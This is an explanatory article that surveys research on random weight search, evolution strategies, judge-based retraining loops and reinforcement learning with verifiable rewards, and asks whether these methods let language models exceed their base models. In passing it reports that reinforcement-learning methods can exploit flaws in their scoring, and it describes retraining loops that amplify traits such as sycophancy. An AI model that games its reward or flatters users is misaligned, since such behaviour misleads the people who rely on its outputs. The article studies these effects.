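Dufour and colleagues claim that RandOpt's gains don't require useful changes near the original weights, but not that such changes are absent. Their language experiments used models with up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured the highest densities of such changes at 32 billion.

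### Do any single copies really improve?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, made 300 copies of a model, each with a random change to its weights. They kept the 20 copies that scored best on one set of questions and tested each of them on a second, held-out set. A kept copy is an *expert* if it still beats the original model on the second set. On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of 18 models, and on average 20% of the kept copies were experts.

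Four in five copies therefore lost their advantage on new questions, and six models yielded no expert. Still, some copies passed a fresh test, which suggests that mutation and selection can produce a single model that beats its only founder. This would be a gain over the best founder, but it would not necessarily mean that the model had solved a new task.

Gröger and colleagues explain the experts as random changes that happen to bring out abilities the model already has. Their main evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, in which they trained one list of numbers for each layer and added it to the layer's output, unchanged for every input. The same addition can't supply a different answer to each question, so the original network must do all the computation that differs between questions. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as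 LoRA fine-tuning (74.5%), whose changes to a layer's output can vary with the input.

On this view, each task has a region of settings in which the model uses the right ability, and random noise should land there more often when the region is wide. Gröger and colleagues measured the region's width for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, and then ran the random search on each. The search found no experts in the narrowest quarter of cases and found them 17% of the time in the widest quarter.

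However, training can add abilities that a constant push can't. Gröger and colleagues examined a model early in its pretraining, after 9 billion tokens. Training with LoRA got it to write in at least 40 of 42 scripts, such as Thai, but the constant push worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens the two methods did about equally well, presumably because the model had learned the scripts by then. Random changes are even less likely than a trained push to supply a missing ability.

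### Adding up many small changes

Evolution strategies use noise in a way that lets progress accumulate. In each round, the developer makes n noisy copies of the current model and scores them. She then converts the scores to standard deviations above or below the round's average, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes, and updates the weights by

θ_new = θ + α × (1/n) Σ F̂ᵢεᵢ

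where εᵢ is copy i's noise, F̂ᵢ is its standardised score and α sets the size of the step. The next round starts from the new weights with new noise.

Copies that score poorly contribute as much to the weight update as copies that score well. Suppose one copy has noise +ε and scores 52, while another has the opposite noise, −ε, and scores 48. Their standardised scores are +1 and −1, so both move the weights in the direction of +ε. In breeding terms, each round makes new mutations and then recombines all of them into a single parent.

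Any one update is mostly noise. With 30 copies of a model that has 3 billion weights, it is almost at right angles to the direction that would raise the score fastest. But if the useful part points roughly the same way each round, after 167 rounds it is 167 times as large as in one round, while the random part is only about 13 times as large (the square root of 167). The averaged model in Dufour and colleagues' experiment resembles the result of a single round, which may be why it gained so little.

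Gan and Isola ran evolution strategies with 30 copies in each of 167 rounds, for a total close to RandOpt's 5,000. This produces one model that answers once, so a later round can build on the whole gain. On Countdown, the 3-billion-weight model's score rose from 10.0% to 55.6%, while PPO and GRPO reached 35.3% and 32.6%. Evolution strategies raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 10.8% to 60.3%, while PPO and GRPO produced no improvement, perhaps because their settings didn't suit the model. On MATH-500, however, evolution strategies lowered the same Llama model's score from 47.0% to 39.1%.

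Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to fine-tune all the weights of billion-weight language models in this way. Until then, researchers had widely assumed that random search would not work with so many weights. Qiu and colleagues report that, compared with established reinforcement-learning methods, it worked better when the reward came only after a long series of steps, was effective on a wider range of base models, and was less prone to exploit flaws in the scoring.

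Evolution strategies need only a score for each altered copy of a model, so they can be used where it's hard to calculate how each weight affects the result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses them to train models to recognize what they know. The score depends on both the model's answer to a question and its separate statement about whether it knows the answer.

These are gains over the best founder, since the base model is the only founder, but it is doubtful that they include newly solved tasks. Dufour and colleagues used the 3-billion-weight model without further training and took a vote over 50 of its ordinary answers. This scored 56.1% on Countdown, slightly more than evolution strategies achieved with a single answer. The set-ups differed slightly, but the similar scores suggest that much of the gain from training came from the model more reliably giving answers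 it could already find.

### When the mutation rate can evolve

In all these experiments, researchers decide how much noise to add. Hintze studied very small language models whose properties affected how accurately they reproduced, so selection could also change the mutation rate.

In one experiment, offspring inherited a text and learned their weights from it from scratch. The population of 100 models started from a single type, and only 5.5% of that type's offspring were exact copies. Most mutations were harmful, and in generations 1 to 3 only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. By generation 16, 92% of offspring were exact copies. All 88 working models in that generation carried the same two mutations, both of which had made copying more accurate. Because the founders were all alike, this large improvement over them must have come from new mutations. It also reduced the supply of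 further mutations, as the share of offspring with any mutation fell from 94.5% to 8%.

The choice of score mattered. In an earlier population, each member's share of offspring was proportional to how quickly it reproduced, whether or not the offspring worked. A mutant that reproduced quickly but had sterile offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and the population died out in generation 18.

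Hintze then ran 100 populations at each of four rates of random change to the weights, which models inherited directly. Each population had up to 5,000 generations to improve at a simple game. The ancestor handled 50% of trials correctly. At every rate, the surviving models averaged only 57–60%, although a perfect strategy existed.

At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out in a *mutational meltdown*, in which harmful changes accumulate faster than selection can remove them. The models' weights encoded both the game strategy and the ability to reproduce, and about 70% of what they encoded was for reproduction. A random change that had any effect was therefore more likely to break reproduction than to improve play. At lower rates, populations lasted longer but produced too few useful changes to improve much. In a separate lineage where the changes affected almost only the strategy,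 selection found a perfect strategy in 107 steps.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate avoided extinction because one model in each had a chance mutation that switched off further mutation, and its descendants took over. If new mutations cause 10% of a normal model's offspring to fail and none of a non-mutating model's, the ratio of non-mutating to normal models grows about eightfold in 20 generations. The non-mutating line then gets neither better nor worse. Hintze tried to prevent these takeovers by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations under this rule died out.

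Selection lowers mutation rates in living things too, but never to zero, because accurate copying takes time and energy and because chance interferes with selection when the remaining benefit is small. Copying a model exactly takes almost no time or energy, so nothing similar stops the decline in models' mutation rates.

A developer can avoid the freezing and the meltdown by copying the models and fixing the noise level herself, as RandOpt and evolution strategies do. Hintze's models were also tiny, with about 10,000 weights in the inheritance experiment, and Gan and Isola's measurements suggest that large pretrained models tolerate random changes much better. But selection can still favour small changes when the variants differ in how much they are changed. Dufour and colleagues gave their variants six strengths of logit bias, from 0.25 to 8, and chose which variants to keep by their scores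 on the 200 questions. In the Qwen models, most of the winners had a bias of 0.25, the weakest.

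## Experiments that retrain a model on the answers a judge keeps

A developer can also get variation without changing any weights, because a language model that answers the same question several times usually gives different answers. A judge, which may be a person, an automatic checker or another model, keeps the answers it prefers. The developer fine-tunes the model on those, and the changed model writes the answers for the next round. This loop can change a model's behaviour a great deal in a few rounds, mostly by making occasional behaviours common. To go further, the loop seems to need information from outside the model, either from an accurate judge or another source of answers.

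### What passes from one round to the next

The judge selects answers, and the next round starts from a model fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning makes the kept answers more likely, but it also changes how the model responds to other questions. The new model may therefore learn either less or more than the kept answers contained. Models can even acquire preferences from training on numbers that seem unrelated to those preferences.

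In *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, researchers ran the loop without a judge, comparable to an unselected control line in a breeding experiment. They trained models to show one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism. In each cycle they sampled text from the latest model and trained a fresh copy of the initial model on it, so only the text carried over. The trait usually stayed level or faded. It grew in only 12 of the 270 trials that trained base models on documents. When the trait did grow, the text also tended to get worse, and one "lucky" model ended up writing only strings of clovers and sparkle emojis.

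The trait grew reliably in one set-up, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. Each cycle continued from the previous model and trained it to favour its own recent answers over the initial model's, which amounts to using a judge that always prefers more of the trait. The growth almost disappeared when the researchers restarted from the initial model each cycle. It seems that retraining alone seldom strengthens a trait and often weakens it, but the measurements were noisy, with only 12 test prompts per trait.

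### Spread and agreement

In July 2026, a researcher on a five-week course tested whether breeding theory could predict the result when a judge selects the answers a model trains on. The researcher fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to take risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt. The judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred. The model then trained on those two. The researcher then measured the model's "value" on held-out prompts. For gambling, this was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's descriptions of its own coding habits were.

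The prediction needs two quantities, which the researcher calculated for each prompt's six answers and averaged over the prompts. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the answers' value scores. *Agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Then

average of the kept answers − average of all six ≈ spread × agreement

The left-hand side is the selection differential from the breeder's equation. If three of the six answers choose the gamble, the spread is 0.5. With an agreement of 0.4, the kept answers should choose it about 0.2 more often than the full set, or 70% of the time. (Breeders would also multiply by the intensity of selection, but for the best two of six draws from a normal distribution this is about 0.95, so leaving it out makes little difference.)

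Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for about four fifths of the variation in the actual differences (R² = 0.80). Some of this fit is arithmetic, because the agreement comes from the same judge scores that decide which answers stay. The forecasts of what happens after training are a better test.

| Forecast | Average error | Average error if one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|
| Value after the next round (340 rounds) | 0.081 | 0.128 |
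| Value at the end of the run, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The one-round forecast assumes that the model's next value will equal the average of the kept answers, which breeders would call a heritability of 1. This forecast was only about a third more accurate than assuming no change, partly because the value changed little in many rounds. The forecast for the whole run is more impressive, because it used only the spread, agreement and mix of answers measured in round one, yet its error rose only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

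A version with random noise added at each step also reproduced how erratic the runs were. Simulated runs changed direction 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.20 for real runs. The bands meant to contain 80% of the real final values contained 89% of them.

### Why the changes slow down

Assuming no change gave an error of 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four, so roughly three quarters of the change happened in the first round.

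The likely reason is that selection reduces the variation among the answers. If a model gambles half the time, all six answers to a prompt make the same choice only about 3% of the time. If it gambles 95% of the time, all six match on nearly three quarters of the prompts, and the judge has nothing to choose between on those prompts. The developer's eight identical copies present the same problem, but with retraining the answers become alike gradually.

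In one run, where the answers had become nearly uniform and the value was stuck, the researcher added answers from the base model to the pool. The spread returned, and the judge's choices began to move the value again. In another run, where the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. This made the agreement −1, and the value fell. Each result comes from a single experiment.

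Agreement is harder to predict than spread because it depends on which answers the judge sees, and training keeps changing those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, agreement drifted enough that some values rose and others fell.

These results come from short loops with two small models, and they concern values rather than ability. They show large changes in a population's average, which is the first meaning of "beyond", but the founder already gave answers of the kind that became common. A model trained narrowly to love gambling may also be a poor guide to how ordinary models change. The same equation should apply to correctness if one scores answers as right or wrong, but the project did not test this.

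### How fresh data preserves diversity

The mathematical theory also predicts that, under ideal conditions, the loop converges on the best answers the first model could already give. Ferbach and colleagues also tried the loop with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the judge favoured aeroplanes, they came to dominate the generated images.

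In a second experiment, the judge favoured any image that an automatic classifier could label confidently. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the loop also selected for those classes, which nobody had intended, and the mix of classes became increasingly uneven. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

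Fresh data protects diversity by limiting what selection can do. Suppose users choose one of K images, and each round trains on λ chosen images for every image from a fixed reference set. If the initial model matches the reference set, Ferbach and colleagues' update rule implies that no image can ever become more than

1 / (1 − λ(K − 1))

times as common as it is in that set, provided λ is less than 1/(K − 1). With four images to choose from and chosen images making up a fifth of the training data, the limit is four times. An answer that starts at one in a million can then never exceed four in a million. Once the chosen images reach a quarter of the data, the formula gives no limit.

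Fresh data matters more if the judge's preferences shift toward what the model produces. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, a simulated user who initially liked aeroplanes chose from a model's images and gradually came to prefer whatever the model produced most. Aeroplanes rose from about 10% of images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially liked cats instead, cats came to dominate. When real images made up 90% of the training data, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

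The accompanying proof guarantees a single outcome only under much stricter conditions. At the preference strength used in these runs, chosen images would have to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, but they made up 10% in the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds are worst-case, so the experiment is the better guide to how much fresh data a developer needs.

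They also found that choosing the fresh data carefully can reduce the amount required. They wanted four classes to stay above 8% each. With evenly mixed real images, all four ended below 8% when real data was half of the total and above it when real data was 80%. When the real data included extra images of the classes at risk, 33% was enough. The developer has to know in advance what is worth protecting for this to work.

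### Several judges

A developer may be able to keep some diversity without fresh data by using judges that favour different answers. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that picks one of two reward functions at random for each choice. If the answers that score well on one reward function score badly on the other, both kinds survive. Under ideal conditions, each kind's final share equals the share of choices made using the reward function that favours it.

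Falahati and colleagues measured variety on CIFAR-10 by the entropy of the image classes, which can be expressed as an equivalent number of equally common classes. That number was 1.0 with a single preference, 3.0 with two equally frequent preferences, and 5.4 with five. Image quality also improved.

Unequal preferences preserved less variety than the ideal theory suggests. When one of two preferences decided 30% of the choices, the result was again about 1.0 class, so the minority's favourite had almost vanished. This may be because the theory assumes a very large number of candidates per choice. With K candidates, a rare type can become at most K times as common in the choices that favour it. If those are 30% of all choices and K is 2 or 3, its overall share still shrinks every round.

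Different judges can slow or prevent the loss of variety, but they don't add answers that the model could never give. A pool of base-model answers can restore types of answer that selection has removed, but it also can't take the loop beyond what the base model could do.

### When the judge knows more than the model

A model trained on selected answers can still outperform the model that produced them. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), researchers trained a network to do arithmetic and used its answers to train a second network. Without selection, the second network did worse than the first, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the first had trained on. They then used a judge to select the answers and varied its quality on a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means perfect selection. Above about 0.6, the second network did better than the first.

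This is a gain over the best founder, and the judge supplied the information that made it possible. A judge can recognise correct answers without being able to produce them, much as checking a sum can be easier than doing it. But the improvement doesn't show that the second network solved problems the first would have failed even with many attempts.

The judge's accuracy may also limit how far the loop can go. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the simpler problem of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. An outside judge improved the estimates at first, but over many rounds they converged on the values the judge favored, so even a slight error in the judge would eventually appear in the model.

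A judge can do more damage if some of its choices are deliberately misleading. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments with such choices, in which adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to correct the result.

Early success is weak evidence that a retraining loop will keep improving a model. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on the same amount of reward-filtered data each round improved at first and then declined. When the amount increased every round, performance generally rose, and more smoothly, although some models still declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

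### Candidates from an outside generator

A developer can have another model write the candidates instead of relying on a model's own answers. *EVOSELECT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write questions and answers for training the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The method keeps a fifth or half of the examples, favouring those that would change a model's weights in similar directions to training on a set of validation questions, and penalising those that resemble many others. This is meant to cover all the kinds of question in the target task, whereas a simpler ranking might choose many examples of the most common kind.

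Li and colleagues ran two rounds on ten benchmarks in science, reasoning and medicine. Averaged over all ten, the accuracies were:

| Training examples | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| All generated examples | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| A random fifth | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| The fifth chosen by EvoSelect | 63.7% | 63.6% |
| A random half | 62.5% | 62.2% |
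| The half chosen by EvoSelect | 64.0% | 63.7% |

Selection helped slightly. The chosen half beat a random half by about 1.5 points in both rounds, while the chosen fifth beat a random fifth by less than a point. The second round did not raise the average. Li and colleagues found that its new examples overlapped heavily with the first round's and had drifted further from the target task. Even an outside generator may therefore soon run short of useful variation.

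The best result is 1.7 points above the base model with 3 billion weights. That model was learning from a stronger generator with 14 billion weights, so if the founders include the generator, this is probably not a gain over the best founder. Li and colleagues also used the larger model as both generator and learner, and report that EvoSelect still generally outperformed other ways of choosing examples.

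## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model could not

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) resembles the retraining loops above, with an automatic checker evaluating the answers. But it also makes wrong answers less likely, and the model writes new answers after every small change to its weights rather than after a whole round of fine-tuning.

The base model is the only founder in these experiments. The trained model usually beats it by a wide margin when each gets one attempt per problem. Researchers disagree about whether training also goes "beyond" the base model in the third sense, by solving new tasks. Some argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, while others argue that it also lets the model solve new ones.

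### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of the studies below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), one of the two standard methods that Gan and Isola compared with random search. One training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
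3. The algorithm calculates an *advantage* for each answer, A = (r − r̄)/σ, where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The algorithm changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If four are right, each right answer's advantage is +1 and each wrong answer's is −1. Training therefore reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare.

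If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the checker's verdict has no effect on the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are therefore the least likely to teach it anything. A group of eight right answers has no effect either. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

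1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures when the model solves the problem half the time, and an 8% chance when it succeeds once in 100 attempts.

### A problem solved once in 1,000 tries

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%, so a test at pass@1024 will probably count the problem as solvable. But a group of eight answers has only a 0.8% chance of containing a success. A developer who goes through the training problems 20 times, drawing eight answers to each problem each time, gets 160 answers to this one and has about a 15% chance of at least one success.

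Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same weights. If it happens to raise the success rate on this problem to one in 100, groups with a success become about ten times as common, and GRPO can then raise the rate further. If it lowers the rate to one in 10,000, pass@1024 falls to about 10%, and the successes that could raise it again almost never occur. Nothing in the training protects rare abilities, so RLVR can lose them without ever penalising them.

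A similar argument suggests that RLVR can't go beyond its base model at all, a limit that researchers sometimes call the *invisible leash*. GRPO directly strengthens only answers that the model samples, and at the start the model samples only what the base model was reasonably likely to write. In the reweighting formula for selection among answers, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add that the number of possible texts is so large that an answer very unlike what the base model usually writes is almost always nonsense and earns no reward. Programs that learn Go by reinforcement learning can keep finding new strategies, but they choose among far fewer moves and often start with no learned preferences.

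This argument leaves out the indirect effects of training. A model that learns to do algebra more carefully on easy problems may become more likely to solve a hard problem it has never solved. These effects are the main possible source of new variation in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and only experiments can show how much they contribute.

### The base model catches up with enough attempts

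Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with RLVR, giving each the same number of attempts. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions. They drew up to 128 answers per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME. They ran similar tests on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. The starting models in those tests already had some further training.

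The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem and needed only one to be correct (pass@128).

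In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 problems and tested it as training went on:

| GRPO training steps | 821 similar test problems, pass@1 | Same problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
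| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement at pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. On the similar problems, another 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The base model's advantage at 256 attempts therefore depends on when training stops, and it also depends on the algorithm. Of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues compared, Reinforce++ finished 0.6 points (about five problems) above the base model at pass@256 on the similar problems. That gap is too small to show that RLVR adds new abilities, but it shows that RLVR doesn't always lower pass@256.

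Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model solved one problem that the base model had not, but failed four that the base model had solved.

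They conclude that the base model could already produce all the reasoning that the trained model used. Part of their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers to two AIME problems had about as low a perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. This is weak evidence, both because it covers only two problems and because averaging can hide a rare but crucial step. If the base model would take one such step in a 1,000-token answer only once in a million attempts, that step raises the perplexity of the whole answer by just 1.4%.

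Training can make a model's answers more alike, which can lower its chance of solving a problem when it gets many attempts (high k). Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better but still worse than the base model, so loss of variety explains only part of the decline. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little.

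Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to solve new problems, but the information came from DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek-R1 counts as one of the founders, the small model probably hasn't gone beyond them.

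### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average, so it would score about 64% at pass@1024. A base model that guesses often may therefore seem to have abilities it lacks.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading the models' solutions. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that each model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could guess without working. The base model then had a valid solution to five of six rarely solved problems (they left out a seventh as unclear), and the trained model to four of six. Guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's successes, though the AIME check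 is very small. In programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, Yue and colleagues also saw the base models catch up with the trained ones.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Under their measure, CoT-Pass@K, a problem counts as solved only if at least one of K answers has both the right result and a valid chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on 17,000 problems, and had another language model judge each solution several times.

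The base model caught up with the trained model on the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose answers the base model couldn't have memorized because the test appeared after its training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to its physics questions and free-form answers, which were unlike anything in the training problems.

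The result depends on the judge, a model with 8 billion weights. It might reject valid but untidy reasoning, which base models probably write more often. Wen and colleagues inspected some of the rejected solutions by hand and agreed with the judge. They also found an improvement in programming, where they didn't need the judge. AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it started from, the distilled 7-billion-weight model above, on most versions of a programming benchmark at up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found no such improvement in a different programming model, which had 14 billion weights and also started from a distilled model. The training recipe or the choice of problems may therefore matter more than whether the developer used RLVR.

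### Problems gained and lost during training

A model's total at pass@256 can fall even if it solves new problems, as long as it loses more than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, checked for this by tracking individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 competition problems, then tested it on three other benchmarks with 976 problems in total. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once.

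| Change from the base model | Problems | At least 2 successes in 256 attempts | At least 5 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved after 2 passes through the training set | 70 of 265 | 27 | 3 |
| Newly solved after 20 passes | 38 of 265 | 17 | 3 |
| No longer solved after 20 passes | 152 of 711 | 91 | 32 |

(In the last row, the successes are the base model's.)

Many of the gains could be luck. If training has changed nothing and a problem has one success in 512 attempts, there is a 50% chance that the success falls in the later 256. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the later 256 is 3%, but only three of the 70 early gains had that many.

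The base model's own results give a rough idea of how many gains to expect from luck. When it went from 128 attempts to 256, it solved about 38 more problems on these benchmarks. Another 256 attempts by the same untrained model would probably have added a few dozen too. On that basis, perhaps half of the 70 early gains came from training, and the 38 gains at the end are about what one would expect with no training at all. (The comparison is rough, since Chen and colleagues seem to have used slightly different scoring rules for the two sets of results.)

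After 20 passes, there were four times as many losses as gains. Luck can't explain this, because the two would be about equal on average if nothing had changed. A third-party developer who saw only the first-attempt scores (pass@1) would have missed the losses. On two of the benchmarks, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

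Chen and colleagues call this *overtraining*. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times as much. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero and less than a trillionth when p is one in eight. Once one answer in a group of eight is right, the problem is very likely solvable within 256 attempts already. More training on it can improve the first attempt but can hardly raise pass@256, and it still makes the model's answers less varied.

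They therefore tried training only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong. GRPO would learn nothing from these, but their version gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of only comparing it with others in its group. Training then makes all eight wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks they tested, but tended to fall when they trained only on problems the model solved more often. The rise is better evidence of expansion than the list of gained problems, because the total solved rose with the same number of attempts. However, eight wrong answers don't show that the model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail all eight attempts in about two cases out of three.

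The final method gives most weight to problems with no right answers or only one, and ignores those with four or more. It kept most of the usual improvement at pass@1. At pass@256, it scored 96.6% on MATH-500 (96.2% for the base model), 81.1% on Minerva (80.9%) and 78.5% on OlympiadBench (78.5%). The only large increase was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three problems out of 30 in a single training run. So the method seems to prevent losses well, but there is little evidence so far that it adds much to what the base model can solve.

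### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues found larger gains by giving the model some help with the hardest problems. In each round of their *curriculum* method, they first draw 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. A stronger teacher model then writes worked solutions to 20–43 of these, and they fine-tune the model on the solutions. Finally, they run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. If the fine-tuned model solves a problem even occasionally, GRPO can reinforce its correct answers.

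They ran three rounds with each of five models and compared the results with ordinary RLVR. The table shows pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Model | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

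On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RLVR ranged from a loss of 15 points for the Llama model to a gain of 14 for Qwen3-8B, so studies that each test only one model could easily reach opposite conclusions about RLVR.

Cai and colleagues also counted the problems left unsolved after 256 attempts. Across the five models, the count fell from 538 before training to 350 after the curriculum. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 that had been solved before training. These counts don't quite fit the benchmark percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86.

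Some of the base models' scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, yet Wen and colleagues used it to judge other models' AIME solutions. The model normally reasons at length, so a tight limit on answer length could explain the score. In that case, part of the improvement would come from learning to finish within that limit.

Even if the gains are real, reinforcement learning didn't produce them alone. The teacher's worked solutions, though very few, added outside information, as in distillation. Cai and colleagues did not test these solutions without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

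### Combining steps that the model already knows

A model can also learn to solve new problems without a teacher if it becomes more reliable at each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem that requires five correct steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time and the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

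Wang and colleagues treat the problem as unsolvable before training because 128 attempts would produce less than one success on average. But the untrained model would have a 27% chance of solving it within 128 attempts, and a 92% chance within 1,024. The effect is much stronger for longer problems. With ten steps, the untrained model would have only a 0.6% chance of success in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model would solve the problem about once in 35 attempts. This resembles the 100-gene example, in which the founders had all the good gene versions between them but any one founder was very unlikely to have them all.

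To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented puzzles based on four systems of algebra, with unfamiliar rules that a model couldn't have memorised. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on 12,800 single-step puzzles, then tested them on 800 puzzles with two to five steps. The success rate on a whole puzzle correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues report that some puzzles went from no success in 128 attempts to a success rate of at least one in eight.

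The training problems in this experiment all had one step, so GRPO never rewarded a solution to a longer puzzle. Any improvement on longer puzzles was therefore a side effect of training, which the invisible-leash argument leaves out. The models also got worse at some puzzles, including single-step ones, even as their average improved. And the method can't work if there is a step the model never gets right, however much it improves at the others.

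### Agents that search for information

Some problems require information from outside the model, and extra attempts may not help if each one allows too few searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to look up the director's name and then search for that person. If it knows neither fact and can search only once per attempt, it can succeed only by guessing, however many attempts it makes.

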